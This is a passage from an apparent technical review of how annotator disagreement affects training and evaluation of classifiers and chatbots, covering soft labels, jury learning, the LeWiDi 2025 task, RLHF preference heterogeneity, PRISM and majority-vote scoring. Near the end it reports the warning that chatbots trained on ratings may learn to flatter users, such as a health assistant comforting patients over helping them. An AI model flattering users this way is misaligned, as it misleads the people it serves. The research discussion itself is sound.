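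With few labels per photograph, individual labels may even work better than soft ones. At five labels each, the cross-entropy was 0.59 for soft labels and 0.56 for individual labels drawn at random. Individual labels did better in all 12 comparisons, which covered three ways of presenting them and between 5 and 50 labels per photograph. But each comparison used only five training runs, too few for any single result to be conclusive after correcting for the number of tests. One possible reason for the difference is that a soft label made from five votes gives the model a chance split as an exact target, while labels that keep changing make that split harder to memorise.

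### What soft labels need and where they fail

Singh and colleagues compared soft and voted labels on ChaosNLI, on a politeness dataset with about seven labels per item, and on 1,103 photographs from CIFAR-10H. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence by 13% on ChaosNLI, 16% on the politeness dataset and 32% on the photographs. The paper gives the average reduction as 32%, but that figure matches only the photographs, and the average of the three is about 20%. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on ChaosNLI and did not change significantly on the other two. Models trained on soft labels were also better at identifying the items people disagree on, but on ChaosNLI the correlation between the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy rose only from 0.13 to 0.28.

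Some of these gains could come from correcting wrong labels, since collecting many new labels per item also improves the majority label. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) separates this effect from that of soft labels, using relabelled images. On the more ambiguous of its two datasets, accuracy was 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points higher with soft labels than with the new majority labels.

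More complex methods do not necessarily do better. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes a large 2025 comparison in which soft labels and separate individual labels both beat more complex ways of training on disagreement. It also argues that matching the human distribution is different from making good decisions. A moderator has to either remove the chatbot's reply or leave it up, and a label of "40% unsafe" doesn't determine which to do.

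Soft labels require several labels per item but no information about who gave them. Even three labels per item are useful. With three, a single reply's soft label can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% "unsafe", but if 40% of annotators would call such replies unsafe, the soft labels of many similar replies will still average about 40%.

Soft labels also preserve flaws in the annotator pool. If the pool has too few members of the community a reply is about, the model learns too low a share of "unsafe" labels. If one annotator in ten clicks at random, the model learns a 5% share of "unsafe" labels for a reply that nobody minds. Developers therefore still need to find careless annotators before training.

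Cheng and colleagues give a more technical reason to prefer votes in some cases. They assume that all annotators apply the same underlying rule and make random mistakes, so their theory doesn't cover groups with opposite views. If the model describes those mistakes correctly, training on all labels finds the rule faster than training on votes. If it describes them wrongly, adding annotators hardly improves a model trained on individual labels but continues to improve one trained on votes. This supports voting when a question has one right answer and the pattern of mistakes is hard to describe. In their experiments, though, training on all labels gave better confidence estimates and fewer classification errors.

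### One output per annotator

Soft labels don't record which annotator gave which label. The main design in *Dealing with Disagreements* keeps that information by giving each annotator a separate output. A shared language model, BERT, turns a post into 768 numbers, and a small final layer for each annotator uses those numbers to predict that person's label. For each post, the training procedure adds up the penalties only for the annotators who labelled it. Every label helps train the shared model, but each annotator's layer learns only from that person's labels. When developers need a single answer for a new post, they take a majority vote of the outputs.

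On the hate speech dataset with 18 annotators from the previous section, this design scored an F1 of 59.5 against the voted labels, compared with 57.3 for an ordinary model trained on those labels. Training a separate model for each annotator scored only 53.5, because some of those models had few labels to train on. The extra layers added about 9% to the training time. Disagreement between the design's outputs also tracked disagreement between annotators better than the ordinary model's confidence did, which could help a moderation team decide which posts a person should check.

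The design did worse on a dataset of emotions with 82 annotators, where it beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. Six of the annotators had fewer than 100 labels in the training data. Annotators marked fear in only about 1.6% of posts on average, so someone with 100 labels would have provided one or two examples of it. Keeping only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels put the design ahead on four emotions, though the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. This also excluded the other 29 annotators, whose views the design was meant to preserve.

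Such sparse annotators are normal in crowdsourcing. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) tested separate outputs for each annotator on three crowdsourced datasets. The outputs predicted individual annotators' labels worse than a single model trained on voted labels. For offensive tweets, their F1 was 61.9, against 66.8 for the single model. The paper's alternative represents each annotator as a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and adds it to the numbers for the text. All annotators then share one final layer. This raised the F1 for offensive tweets to 69.7.

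The shared layer makes learning easier partly because it assumes that annotators differ in a simple way. As Mokhberian and colleagues describe it, the layer is linear, so the annotator's numbers change the scores by the same amount for every text. For a yes-or-no question, this gives each person a single strictness setting, which can't represent the annotators mentioned earlier who are strict about swearing but lenient about racism. Separate outputs can represent such annotators if they have labelled enough posts. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tries an approach between the two, clustering annotators by how much they agree.

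### Letting the user choose the jury

A model that predicts each annotator's label still doesn't tell developers whose label to act on. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, leave that choice to the user of the system, in four steps:

1. The user describes who should fill each of twelve seats, for example a Black woman or a conservative man.
2. The system draws annotators from the dataset who fit the descriptions and predicts how toxic each of them would find a comment, from 0 to 4.
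3. It averages the twelve predictions, then repeats the draw until it has 100 juries.
4. It reports the median of the 100 averages as the verdict.

For the reply in the running example, a jury of two community members and ten other people would cast an average of 2 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.3 = 4.6 votes for "unsafe", so it would usually say "safe". A jury of eight community members and four others would average 7.6 votes and usually say "unsafe". Each person's predicted opinion stays the same, so the verdict changes only because the jury's makeup does. The user has to decide openly how much weight the community gets, whereas in a standard dataset that weight depends on which annotators were recruited.

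The model that predicts the votes works like a film recommender, combining numbers that represent the text, the annotator and the groups the annotator belongs to. Gordon and colleagues trained it on 107,620 comments with five ratings each, from 17,280 annotators, most of whom rated about 20 comments. On new comments, the average error for an individual rating was 0.90 points for an ordinary model, 0.81 for a version given only the annotators' groups, and 0.61 for the full version. This fits the findings of Orlikowski's teams that identifying the individual annotator improves predictions much more than using their demographics. Among the racial groups, the error fell the most for Black annotators, from 1.12 to 0.65.

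As the previous section mentioned, changing the jury altered 14% of decisions. Sixteen online moderators had designed the juries for an imaginary platform. The altered decisions were mostly about contested comments, on which two annotators disagreed 46% of the time, compared with 37% for other comments.

Jury learning needs the most data of the three designs, because the dataset must record who each annotator is and every background trait that a user might ask for. Even then, some combinations of traits are too rare, and Gordon and colleagues had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions because too few annotators matched them. The moderators also gave non-binary people a share of jury seats 31.5 times their share of the original annotations, so any errors in predicting those few annotators' ratings would count for much more.

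The jurors also never see the comment. An error of 0.61 is large on a scale where one point separates "not toxic" from "slightly toxic", although errors partly cancel out across a jury. A user can also choose jurors to get the verdict they want. Gordon and colleagues recommend that organisations publish the composition of their juries, which would let outsiders object but wouldn't stop anyone from choosing a biased jury.

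### A test on hate speech

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, argue that better training cannot solve the problem of contested items and that developers should change how they collect labels. They used HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on about half the posts. In 43% of the disputed test posts, they were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", which Muhumuza and colleagues call the boundary. In the other 57%, at least one annotator chose "normal", so much of the disagreement lies outside that boundary.

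They trained three versions of BERT and scored them all against the voted labels.

| Measure | Voted labels | Soft labels | One output per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed posts voted "offensive" | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong at the boundary | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

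To check whether the disagreements were only careless mistakes, Muhumuza and colleagues looked at the words that annotators had highlighted to justify their labels. For each pair of annotators on a boundary post, they divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. The average was 0.59 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.57 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference that chance could easily explain. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels.

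This is good evidence that the annotators had read the posts, but it doesn't show that they held different values. Two people can highlight the same slur and disagree only because the guidelines didn't define the limits of "offensive". Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post are too few to distinguish real differences in threshold from noise.

The gap between agreed and disputed posts is weaker evidence against the training methods than it looks, because the vote of three people is itself unreliable on disputed posts. Suppose that for every post in a dataset, 60% of the public would say "offensive" and 40% would say "hate speech". A perfect model would know this and always answer "offensive". Three random annotators would be unanimous on 28% of the posts, and on those the model would match them

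0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280 = 77%

of the time. On the other posts, which split two to one, it would match the vote only 60% of the time. The perfect model would therefore show a gap of 17 percentage points between agreed and disputed posts, although all the posts are equally divisive.

When people choose between two labels, the best possible accuracy on posts with a two-to-one split is the share of the public that holds the more common view. An accuracy of 58% could be close to the best possible if opinion on the disputed posts is nearly even, or poor if most of the splits came from one careless annotator. The models surely make some mistakes, since many posts in HateXplain are presumably clear-cut and a good model should get more than 80% of the posts annotators agree on right. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the models' mistakes would take many more labels per post.

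Accuracy is also a poor test of soft labels. When two people say "offensive" and one says "hate speech", the soft label and the voted label have the same top answer, and accuracy depends only on the top answer. The benefit should appear in the probabilities, but the study compares those only through the models' confidence when they are wrong. (A later section covers ways to correct confidence after training.)

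The separate outputs did not get a fair test either. Muhumuza and colleagues averaged the predictions of 106 outputs, which, as they acknowledge, turns individual views back into a consensus. They attribute averaging to *Dealing with Disagreements*, which had the outputs vote instead, though voting also restores a consensus. Some outputs were trained on as few as 50 posts, which may help explain the collapse on "offensive" posts. A better test would compare each output's predictions with new labels from the annotator it models. The lower confidence could still be useful for sending contested posts to a person. However, averaging contradictory outputs lowers confidence whether the contradictions come from real differences of view or from poor training.

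In this study, which used one small language model and one dataset, neither soft labels nor averaged outputs improved the match with two-to-one votes. To collect better labels, Muhumuza and colleagues mainly suggest a graded scale of harm, for example from 1 to 5, which they predict would reduce disagreement at the boundary. That is uncertain, because *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, cites evidence that finer scales increase the variation between annotators. A graded scale could still be worthwhile, because a disagreement between 3 and 4 is less serious than one between "offensive" and "hate speech".

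### The 2025 shared task

A competition called Learning with Disagreements offers a broader test, because it scores models on disagreement directly and doesn't use voted labels. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on its third edition, which 15 teams entered. It had four datasets:

- 7,036 conversational replies that 872 people rated for sarcasm from 1 to 6
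- 18,778 replies from Twitter and Reddit, in nine languages, that 506 people marked as ironic or not
- 500 pairs of questions that four people rated from −5 to 5 for how closely they paraphrase each other
- the 500 sentence pairs from VariErr, labelled by four people

Teams could predict the label distribution for each item, the label each annotator would give, or both. For irony and VariErr, the score for distributions was the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and actual shares. Predicting 90 to 10 for an item that split 60 to 40 would score 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. For the two rating scales, it was the average number of steps the predicted ratings would have to move to match the real ones. The score for individual labels was the share of wrong labels for irony and VariErr, and the average distance from the real rating, as a fraction of the scale, for the rating scales.

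The table shows scores for Opt-ICL (the overall winner), a smaller system called twinhter, and a baseline that always predicts the most common distribution or label. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

| Dataset | What the system predicts | Opt-ICL | twinhter | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Distribution | 0.75 | 0.84 | 1.17 |
| Sarcasm | Individual labels | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
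| Irony | Distribution | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Irony | Individual labels | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrase | Distribution | 1.20 | 0.98 | 3.23 |
| Paraphrase | Individual labels | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| VariErr | Distribution | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| VariErr | Individual labels | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.35 |

Opt-ICL is a large language model that its developers trained first on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement and then on each of the competition's datasets. To predict an annotator's labels, it receives as many of that person's earlier labels as fit into the prompt. These examples greatly improved its predictions, while demographics had a negligible effect. The system twinhter uses the much smaller BERT and treats each pair of text and annotator as a separate training example. It did best on the two datasets with only four annotators, who each labelled every item and gave written reasons.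 The top systems also used these reasons.

The three best teams all predicted each annotator's labels first and then combined them into a distribution. That suggests modelling individual annotators is useful even for developers who only want the overall split. It isn't essential, though, because a team called PromotionGo tied for first on irony distributions, with a score of 0.43, without using any information about the annotators.

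The irony results show how hard it is to predict individuals in a large crowd. Opt-ICL got 29% of the labels wrong, compared with 32% for always giving the most common answer. Some of this error is unavoidable because people are not fully consistent. Xu and Jurgens cite a finding by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators changed their answers about 25% of the time when they saw the same item again. At that rate, even a perfect model of each person would get between 15% and 25% of their yes-or-no labels wrong, depending on whether people waver a little on every item or a lot on a few.

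Xu and Jurgens find that the most successful methods in the works they survey use *partial pooling*, which lets annotators differ but also learns from what they have in common. In a typical version, the estimate for someone with 20 labels stays close to the average annotator, while the estimate for someone with 5,000 labels depends almost entirely on their own answers. The embeddings in jury learning and the shared network in *Dealing with Disagreements* are both forms of partial pooling. Xu and Jurgens consider the evidence on adding demographics mixed. They also note that few methods model the effect of the question's wording or the form's design, so a model may attribute the form's effects to the people who filled it in.

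The shared task also didn't test whether systems could predict the views of someone new, because every annotator in its test data had already appeared in the training data. Developers would have to make such predictions in practice, since most people affected by a content filter or a chatbot have never labelled anything. These people have no earlier answers for a system to use, and annotators' earlier answers were what helped Opt-ICL the most.

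## Disagreement in the preference data that trains chatbots

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a chatbot on people's choices between two replies to the same prompt. Its reward model gives each reply a single score, however much people disagree about that reply.

### From choices to scores

The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula:

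P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two replies, and the prediction depends only on the gap between them, r_A − r_B. The formula predicts that people choose A 50% of the time when the gap is 0, 73% when it is 1, and 95% when it is 3. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the cross-entropy between the predicted and actual choices. If 60% of choices favour A, the fitted gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

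Developers then train the chatbot to raise its average score without changing its original behaviour too much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard solution, which multiplies the original probability of each reply by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β lets the chatbot change more. Suppose it starts out equally likely to give A or B. With β = 1, it gives A 60% of the time after training. With β = 0.1, the odds of A become 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1, so it gives A 98% of the time. A modest majority among annotators can therefore produce a chatbot that almost never gives the other reply. Direct preference optimization, a common alternative, skips the separate reward model but relies on the same formula.

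### Slight leanings or opposing camps

A gap of 0.41 can describe very different populations. Everyone might lean slightly towards A and choose it 60% of the time. Or 60% of people might always choose A and 40% always choose B. Or 20% might always choose A while the other 80% have no preference and pick at random, which brings A's share to 60%. If each annotator makes one anonymous choice, all three populations produce the same data, no matter how many people answer.

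Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* and work out what extra data would help. The table applies their results to the three populations.

| Population | Two different people disagree | One person asked twice gives different answers | People who would say "no preference" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans 60 to 40 | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| Two firm camps | 48% | 0% | 0% |
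| 20% firm, 80% indifferent | 48% | 40% | 80% |

As with safety labels, asking the same people again helps distinguish firm disagreement from slight preferences. It does not identify indifference, because people with slight preferences also change their answers. Identifying indifference requires a "no preference" button on the form.

The distinction affects what developers should do. If everyone leans slightly towards A, pooling the choices loses little. If there are two camps, developers might give different people different replies, and if most people are indifferent, either reply will do. Saravanan and colleagues tested a rule for choosing between these approaches on simulated data. With anonymous choices alone, the rule did little better than chance. It became reliable only when they added both repeated questions and a "no preference" option.

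The proof assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first, except through the person's view. An annotator who remembers the first answer and repeats it to seem consistent would appear to belong to a group with firm views. The simulation also used 512 anonymous choices per question, so developers would realistically run such a check on a small sample.

Linking different choices by the same person is cheaper than asking anyone the same question twice. Shirali and colleagues show that pairs of linked choices are enough to estimate how much the gap between two replies' scores varies from person to person, and so to partly correct the training. Developers could collect such pairs by storing an anonymous annotator number with each choice. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, also argue for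 feedback richer than a choice between two replies.

### What the score measures when people differ

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. This usually includes the annotator's identity, mood and understanding of the instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on data with hidden context ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory. A reply's Borda count is the share of comparisons it would win against the other possible replies, averaged over everyone, regardless of how much the reply matters to each person.

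They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to each low-income student, who make up 20% of users, and costs everyone else 1 point of annoyance. On average it is worth

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points.

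But 80% of choices favor the reply without the information, so the reward model scores that reply 1.39 points higher. The chatbot learns to leave out advice that some students need to work out how to afford college.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from such choices, even with unlimited data. The reward model does rank replies by their average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, and ordinary carelessness may come close to this. Problems arise when a reply matters far more to some people than to others. Even then, the researchers warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

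The Borda count also depends on which replies developers compare. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, one group likes the first of three replies best, and an equally large group likes the second best. Increasing the third reply's share of the comparisons from 2% to 4% changes which of the first two ranks higher, although nobody's opinion has changed.

In another of their examples, three equally large groups score summaries of different lengths. The first group gives long summaries 4 points, medium ones 1 and short ones 0. The second swaps the scores for long and short, and the third gives medium summaries 1 point and the others 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 points, and medium ones average 1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, though, medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons against either long or short ones, so the compromise ranks first. The chatbot's training can magnify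 this tiny margin.

To see how often this might matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated scores for the answer options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as a rival could change the ranking in 20% of the questions and the top answer in 9%. The options were survey answers about subjects such as electric cars, so the figures don't measure how often this happens with chatbot replies.

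Borda counts also reward dishonesty, because an annotator who wants A to rank first can improve A's chances by ranking its closest rival below replies that the annotator considers worse than that rival.

### Predicting a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each reply. In one version, it predicts a mean m and a spread s, and the probability that A beats B becomes

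Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below the given value. A 60 to 40 split needs the fraction to be about 0.25. The mean gap could be 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, or 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. The model has to choose between these by looking at how each reply fares against many others, and by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. (A second version replaces the bell curve with a probability for each of several fixed scores.)

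They tested the method on a dataset in which annotators chose the more helpful reply in one half and the less harmful reply in the other. The reward model had no information about which half a comparison came from. The bell-curve version could attribute 89% of the variation in scores to the text for the helpfulness half alone, 77% for the harmlessness half and 53% for both together, so the method did detect that information was missing.

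They then gave the reward models pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The table shows the version with fixed scores.

| Reward model trained on both halves | Prefers the harmful reply | Picks the more helpful reply to harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One score per reply | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, judged by its average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
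| Distribution, judged by its low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from judging replies by the low end of the distribution, which penalizes a reply that scores well on one standard and terribly on the other. Predicting the distribution without using its low end made the reward model slightly worse.

This is good evidence that the method can detect two sets of instructions mixed into one dataset, but weaker evidence that it can detect differences in people's values, because the experiment didn't vary who the annotators were. A wide distribution could also come from random noise, which Siththaranjan and colleagues count as hidden context too. Developers can use the method to flag contested replies for review, but not to determine whether the annotators form two groups with different preferences.

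### PRISM: ratings linked to people

Few datasets record which person gave each preference. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) does so for 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants first described their background, their values and how they wanted a chatbot to behave. They then talked with 21 language models on topics of their choice. Kirk and colleagues asked each person for two conversations about their values, two about something controversial and two about anything.

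Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The software stored each rating as a number from 1 to 100, which participants did not see. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies, each linked to a participant's profile.

In the opening survey, most participants agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether it should reflect their own values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

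The slider records how strongly people feel, which a choice between two replies does not. However, Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that such scores are harder to compare between people than rankings, since one person's 80 may mean the same as another's 60. Participants also wrote their own prompts, so a difference between two groups' average ratings may come from what they talked about. The shared conversations in DICES avoid this problem. PRISM includes samples meant to match the UK and US populations, but overall its participants are disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all speak English.

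### When one person gives different answers

The case for preserving differences depends on people having stable preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that people always have them. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind.

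Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM in which one person rated the same reply from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. The average difference was 35 points. One participant rated a friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a view on the spot. For example, someone rated a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers attributed four more cases to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view.

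These cases show that large reversals happen but not how often, because the paper doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. It does report that 136 of 683 pairs of similar items in PRISM (20%) had ratings at least 15 points apart. The replies were identical in only 65 of those 136 pairs, so in the others people may have liked one reply better. An appendix gives a rate of about 55% for a wider pool of 43,933 pairs.

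Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers considered the two prompts in each of three pairs to be the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a more technical version. Across all annotators, the technical version averaged 65 and the other 80, so some people may not have understood how dangerous the technical version was. That would be a lack of knowledge, which is different from having no view.

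To measure the effect on labels, they calculated an *inconsistency ratio* for each annotator. They divided the variance of the person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of equally large random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio of 1 means the theme made no difference. Most annotators were below 1, so their ratings had at least some structure. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. The paper's main result is that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm label for 18.6% of prompts.

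The ratio behind that figure compares ratings of different prompts, so someone who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones may look less consistent than someone who calls all of them harmful. This could also explain why the "consistent" annotators were stricter. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 labels changed when the draws came only from the more consistent half, and 11 changed when they came only from the less consistent half. Some labels would also change if the draws came from a random half, but the paper doesn't report how many.

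The exact repeats and reworded prompts are still the strongest evidence that some apparent diversity doesn't reflect stable views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographics and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so developers can't screen for it in advance, but they can measure it by repeating some items. In the paper's example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 project. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is unknown whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent answers produces a better reward model.

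### More than one acceptable reply

People may also seem to disagree because the form makes them choose between two replies when they would accept either. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Malaysia in *Hidden Consensus*. A chatbot asked when the country became independent could say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A system that keeps only the most popular answer would drop one of these dates.

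The study had 20 participants and 107 prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work. Three randomly assigned participants judged three replies to each prompt. They could accept any number of the replies and gave a short reason for each judgement. For 85 of the prompts (79%), at least two replies each had the support of two or more participants. Participants accepted more than one reply in 70% of their 321 responses.

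Chance would produce about the same figure as the 79%, so it is weak evidence that participants agreed on several replies. Participants accepted 625 of 963 replies, or 65%. If they had accepted replies at random at that rate, each reply would have had a 72% chance of majority support, and 80% of prompts would have had at least two replies with majority support. Chua and colleagues also report that 21.5% of prompts had two or more replies that all three participants accepted, compared with about 18% expected from random answers.

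The participants' written reasons are better evidence that their judgements were meaningful. For example, participants accepted one reply to a prompt about solidarity with Gaza at work because it weighed moral principles against career obligations and offered realistic options. The study also clearly shows that people often find several replies acceptable, which a forced choice hides. It doesn't show how much of this information a real reward model loses, because Chua and colleagues didn't train one. A reward model scores every reply, so two acceptable replies can both score well. The information is lost mainly when training pushes the chatbot to give the highest-scoring reply almost every time.

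### Separate scores for groups

If raters fall into distinct groups, developers can train a separate reward model for each. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tested this by simulating 60 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical replies and generating 971 comparisons. A single reward model predicted 46.9% of choices correctly, while separate models for three inferred groups predicted 67.9%. The gap between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

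This is weak evidence, even for a simulation. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the single model was a poor baseline. The paper describes a majority dominating two minorities, but the groups were the same size, with 20 programmed raters each. The inferred groups also only partly matched the programmed ones.

A developer who needs one chatbot for everyone still has to combine the groups' scores. Shirali and colleagues favour the average and show how to learn it from unanimous choices alone. Suppose one group's score gap between A and B is 2 and another's is −1. The odds that both groups choose A, as opposed to both choosing B, are e² × e⁻¹ = e¹. The logarithm of these odds is the sum of the two gaps, which is twice their average. In a test with real chatbot conversations and three simulated types of user, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from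 89.6% to 93.9%.

The method discards every comparison on which the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any direct training method of this kind that learns the right average must also discard them. Training one reward model per group and averaging their scores uses all the data, but takes more computing power and storage.

All these methods depend on how people are grouped. Kirk and colleagues let participants describe their ethnicity and religion in their own words, because no fixed list fits everyone, but then had to sort the answers into categories for their statistics. Orlikowski's teams found that demographic groups also predict individual labels poorly. Developers can instead infer groups from people's choices, but the people in an inferred group may not know that it exists, which makes it hard for them to object to how it represents them.

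### Protecting the worst-off group

Picking the reply with the highest average score can leave a small group badly served. To avoid this, the "max-min" rule picks the reply whose lowest group score is highest. Shirali and colleagues object that people's choices don't contain enough information to apply this rule.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 |

The lowest score is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks B. Adding 10 to both of Group 2's scores leaves the gap between A and B unchanged, so the formula predicts the same choices. But the lowest scores are now 3 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks A. The average favours A both times. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages avoid this problem.

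The objection is sound for choices between two replies, but averages have a related weakness. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a large gap means that someone chooses consistently, but it doesn't measure how much they have at stake. A student who needs the Pell Grant and one who is mildly bored by it may both choose with perfect consistency. To protect the worst-off, developers need evidence from outside the choices about how much each group stands to lose. Shirali and colleagues accept that policymakers may have good reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight.

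*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the groups' preferences as competing goals. Its method looks for chatbots that could not serve one group better without serving another worse. This rules out needlessly bad compromises, but several options usually remain, and someone has to choose between them.

### A model for each person

Personal reward models do not rely on fixed groups. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, infer a hidden description of each user and predict rewards from it. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that a chatbot trained on averaged preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. If 60% of people want direct answers and 40% want caveats, a personal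 model can satisfy both groups.

This is persuasive for length, tone and technical detail, but less so when a reply affects people outside the conversation. A user who enjoys demeaning jokes about a community may be happier with a chatbot that tells such jokes, but the community may not be. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of filter bubbles, manipulation and locking people into their current values. If millions of people each get their preferred account of public events, they may share fewer facts.

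Any chatbot trained on people's ratings may learn to flatter, and a personal model can learn exactly what a particular user likes to hear. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that a health assistant could learn to give answers that comfort patients in the moment instead of answers that help them over time. Personal models also need stable preferences. A personal model for the participant who rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100 would mostly learn noise.

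Gârbacea proposes "bounded" personalisation, which lets replies vary between users within safety limits that apply to everyone. Setting those limits requires a single answer to questions on which people disagree. In the running example, 40% of the public would put the reply outside the limits and 60% would allow it, and giving each user a personal model doesn't settle which group should set the limits.

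## Test scores, model comparisons and automated judges

Most tests of trained models label each item by majority vote, so a model's score measures how often its answer matches the majority's, even when that majority is small.

### A perfect score on a divided item

The best single answer for the chatbot reply that 60% of the public calls safe is "safe". If the test stores the public's majority label, a model that answers "safe" scores 100% on this reply, although only 60% of people agree with that answer.

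Suppose a test has 1,000 replies. On 700 of them, 95% of people agree, and the other 300 split people 60 to 40. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 100%, but a randomly chosen person would agree with it only

0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 84.5%

of the time. No model that gives one answer per reply could do better.

The score also depends on panel size. On the replies that split 60 to 40, the same model would score 65% against the majority votes of three-person panels and 98% against those of 101-person panels, although 60% of people would agree with it in both cases. Scores from two tests are hard to compare unless the panels were about the same size.

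### Scoring a model against individual people

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, proposed measuring what share of people would agree with a model's decisions. Comparing the model with every individual label would be too harsh, because some labels are slips. They therefore compare it with each annotator's *primary label*, the one that person would give most often if asked about the item many times with no memory of earlier answers. ("Deconvolution" is a mathematical term for separating a signal from the distortion mixed into it.) For a yes-or-no question, the method has four steps:

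1. Find the rate r at which people contradict themselves when they label the same item twice. If each label has a probability f of not being the primary one, then r = 2f(1 − f), so f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2.
2. Correct the label distribution. If a share p of the labels say "unsafe", the share of people whose primary label is "unsafe" is (p − f) / (1 − 2f), or zero if that is negative.
3. Draw at least ten labels for each item from the corrected distribution.
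4. Score the model against these labels with any standard measure.

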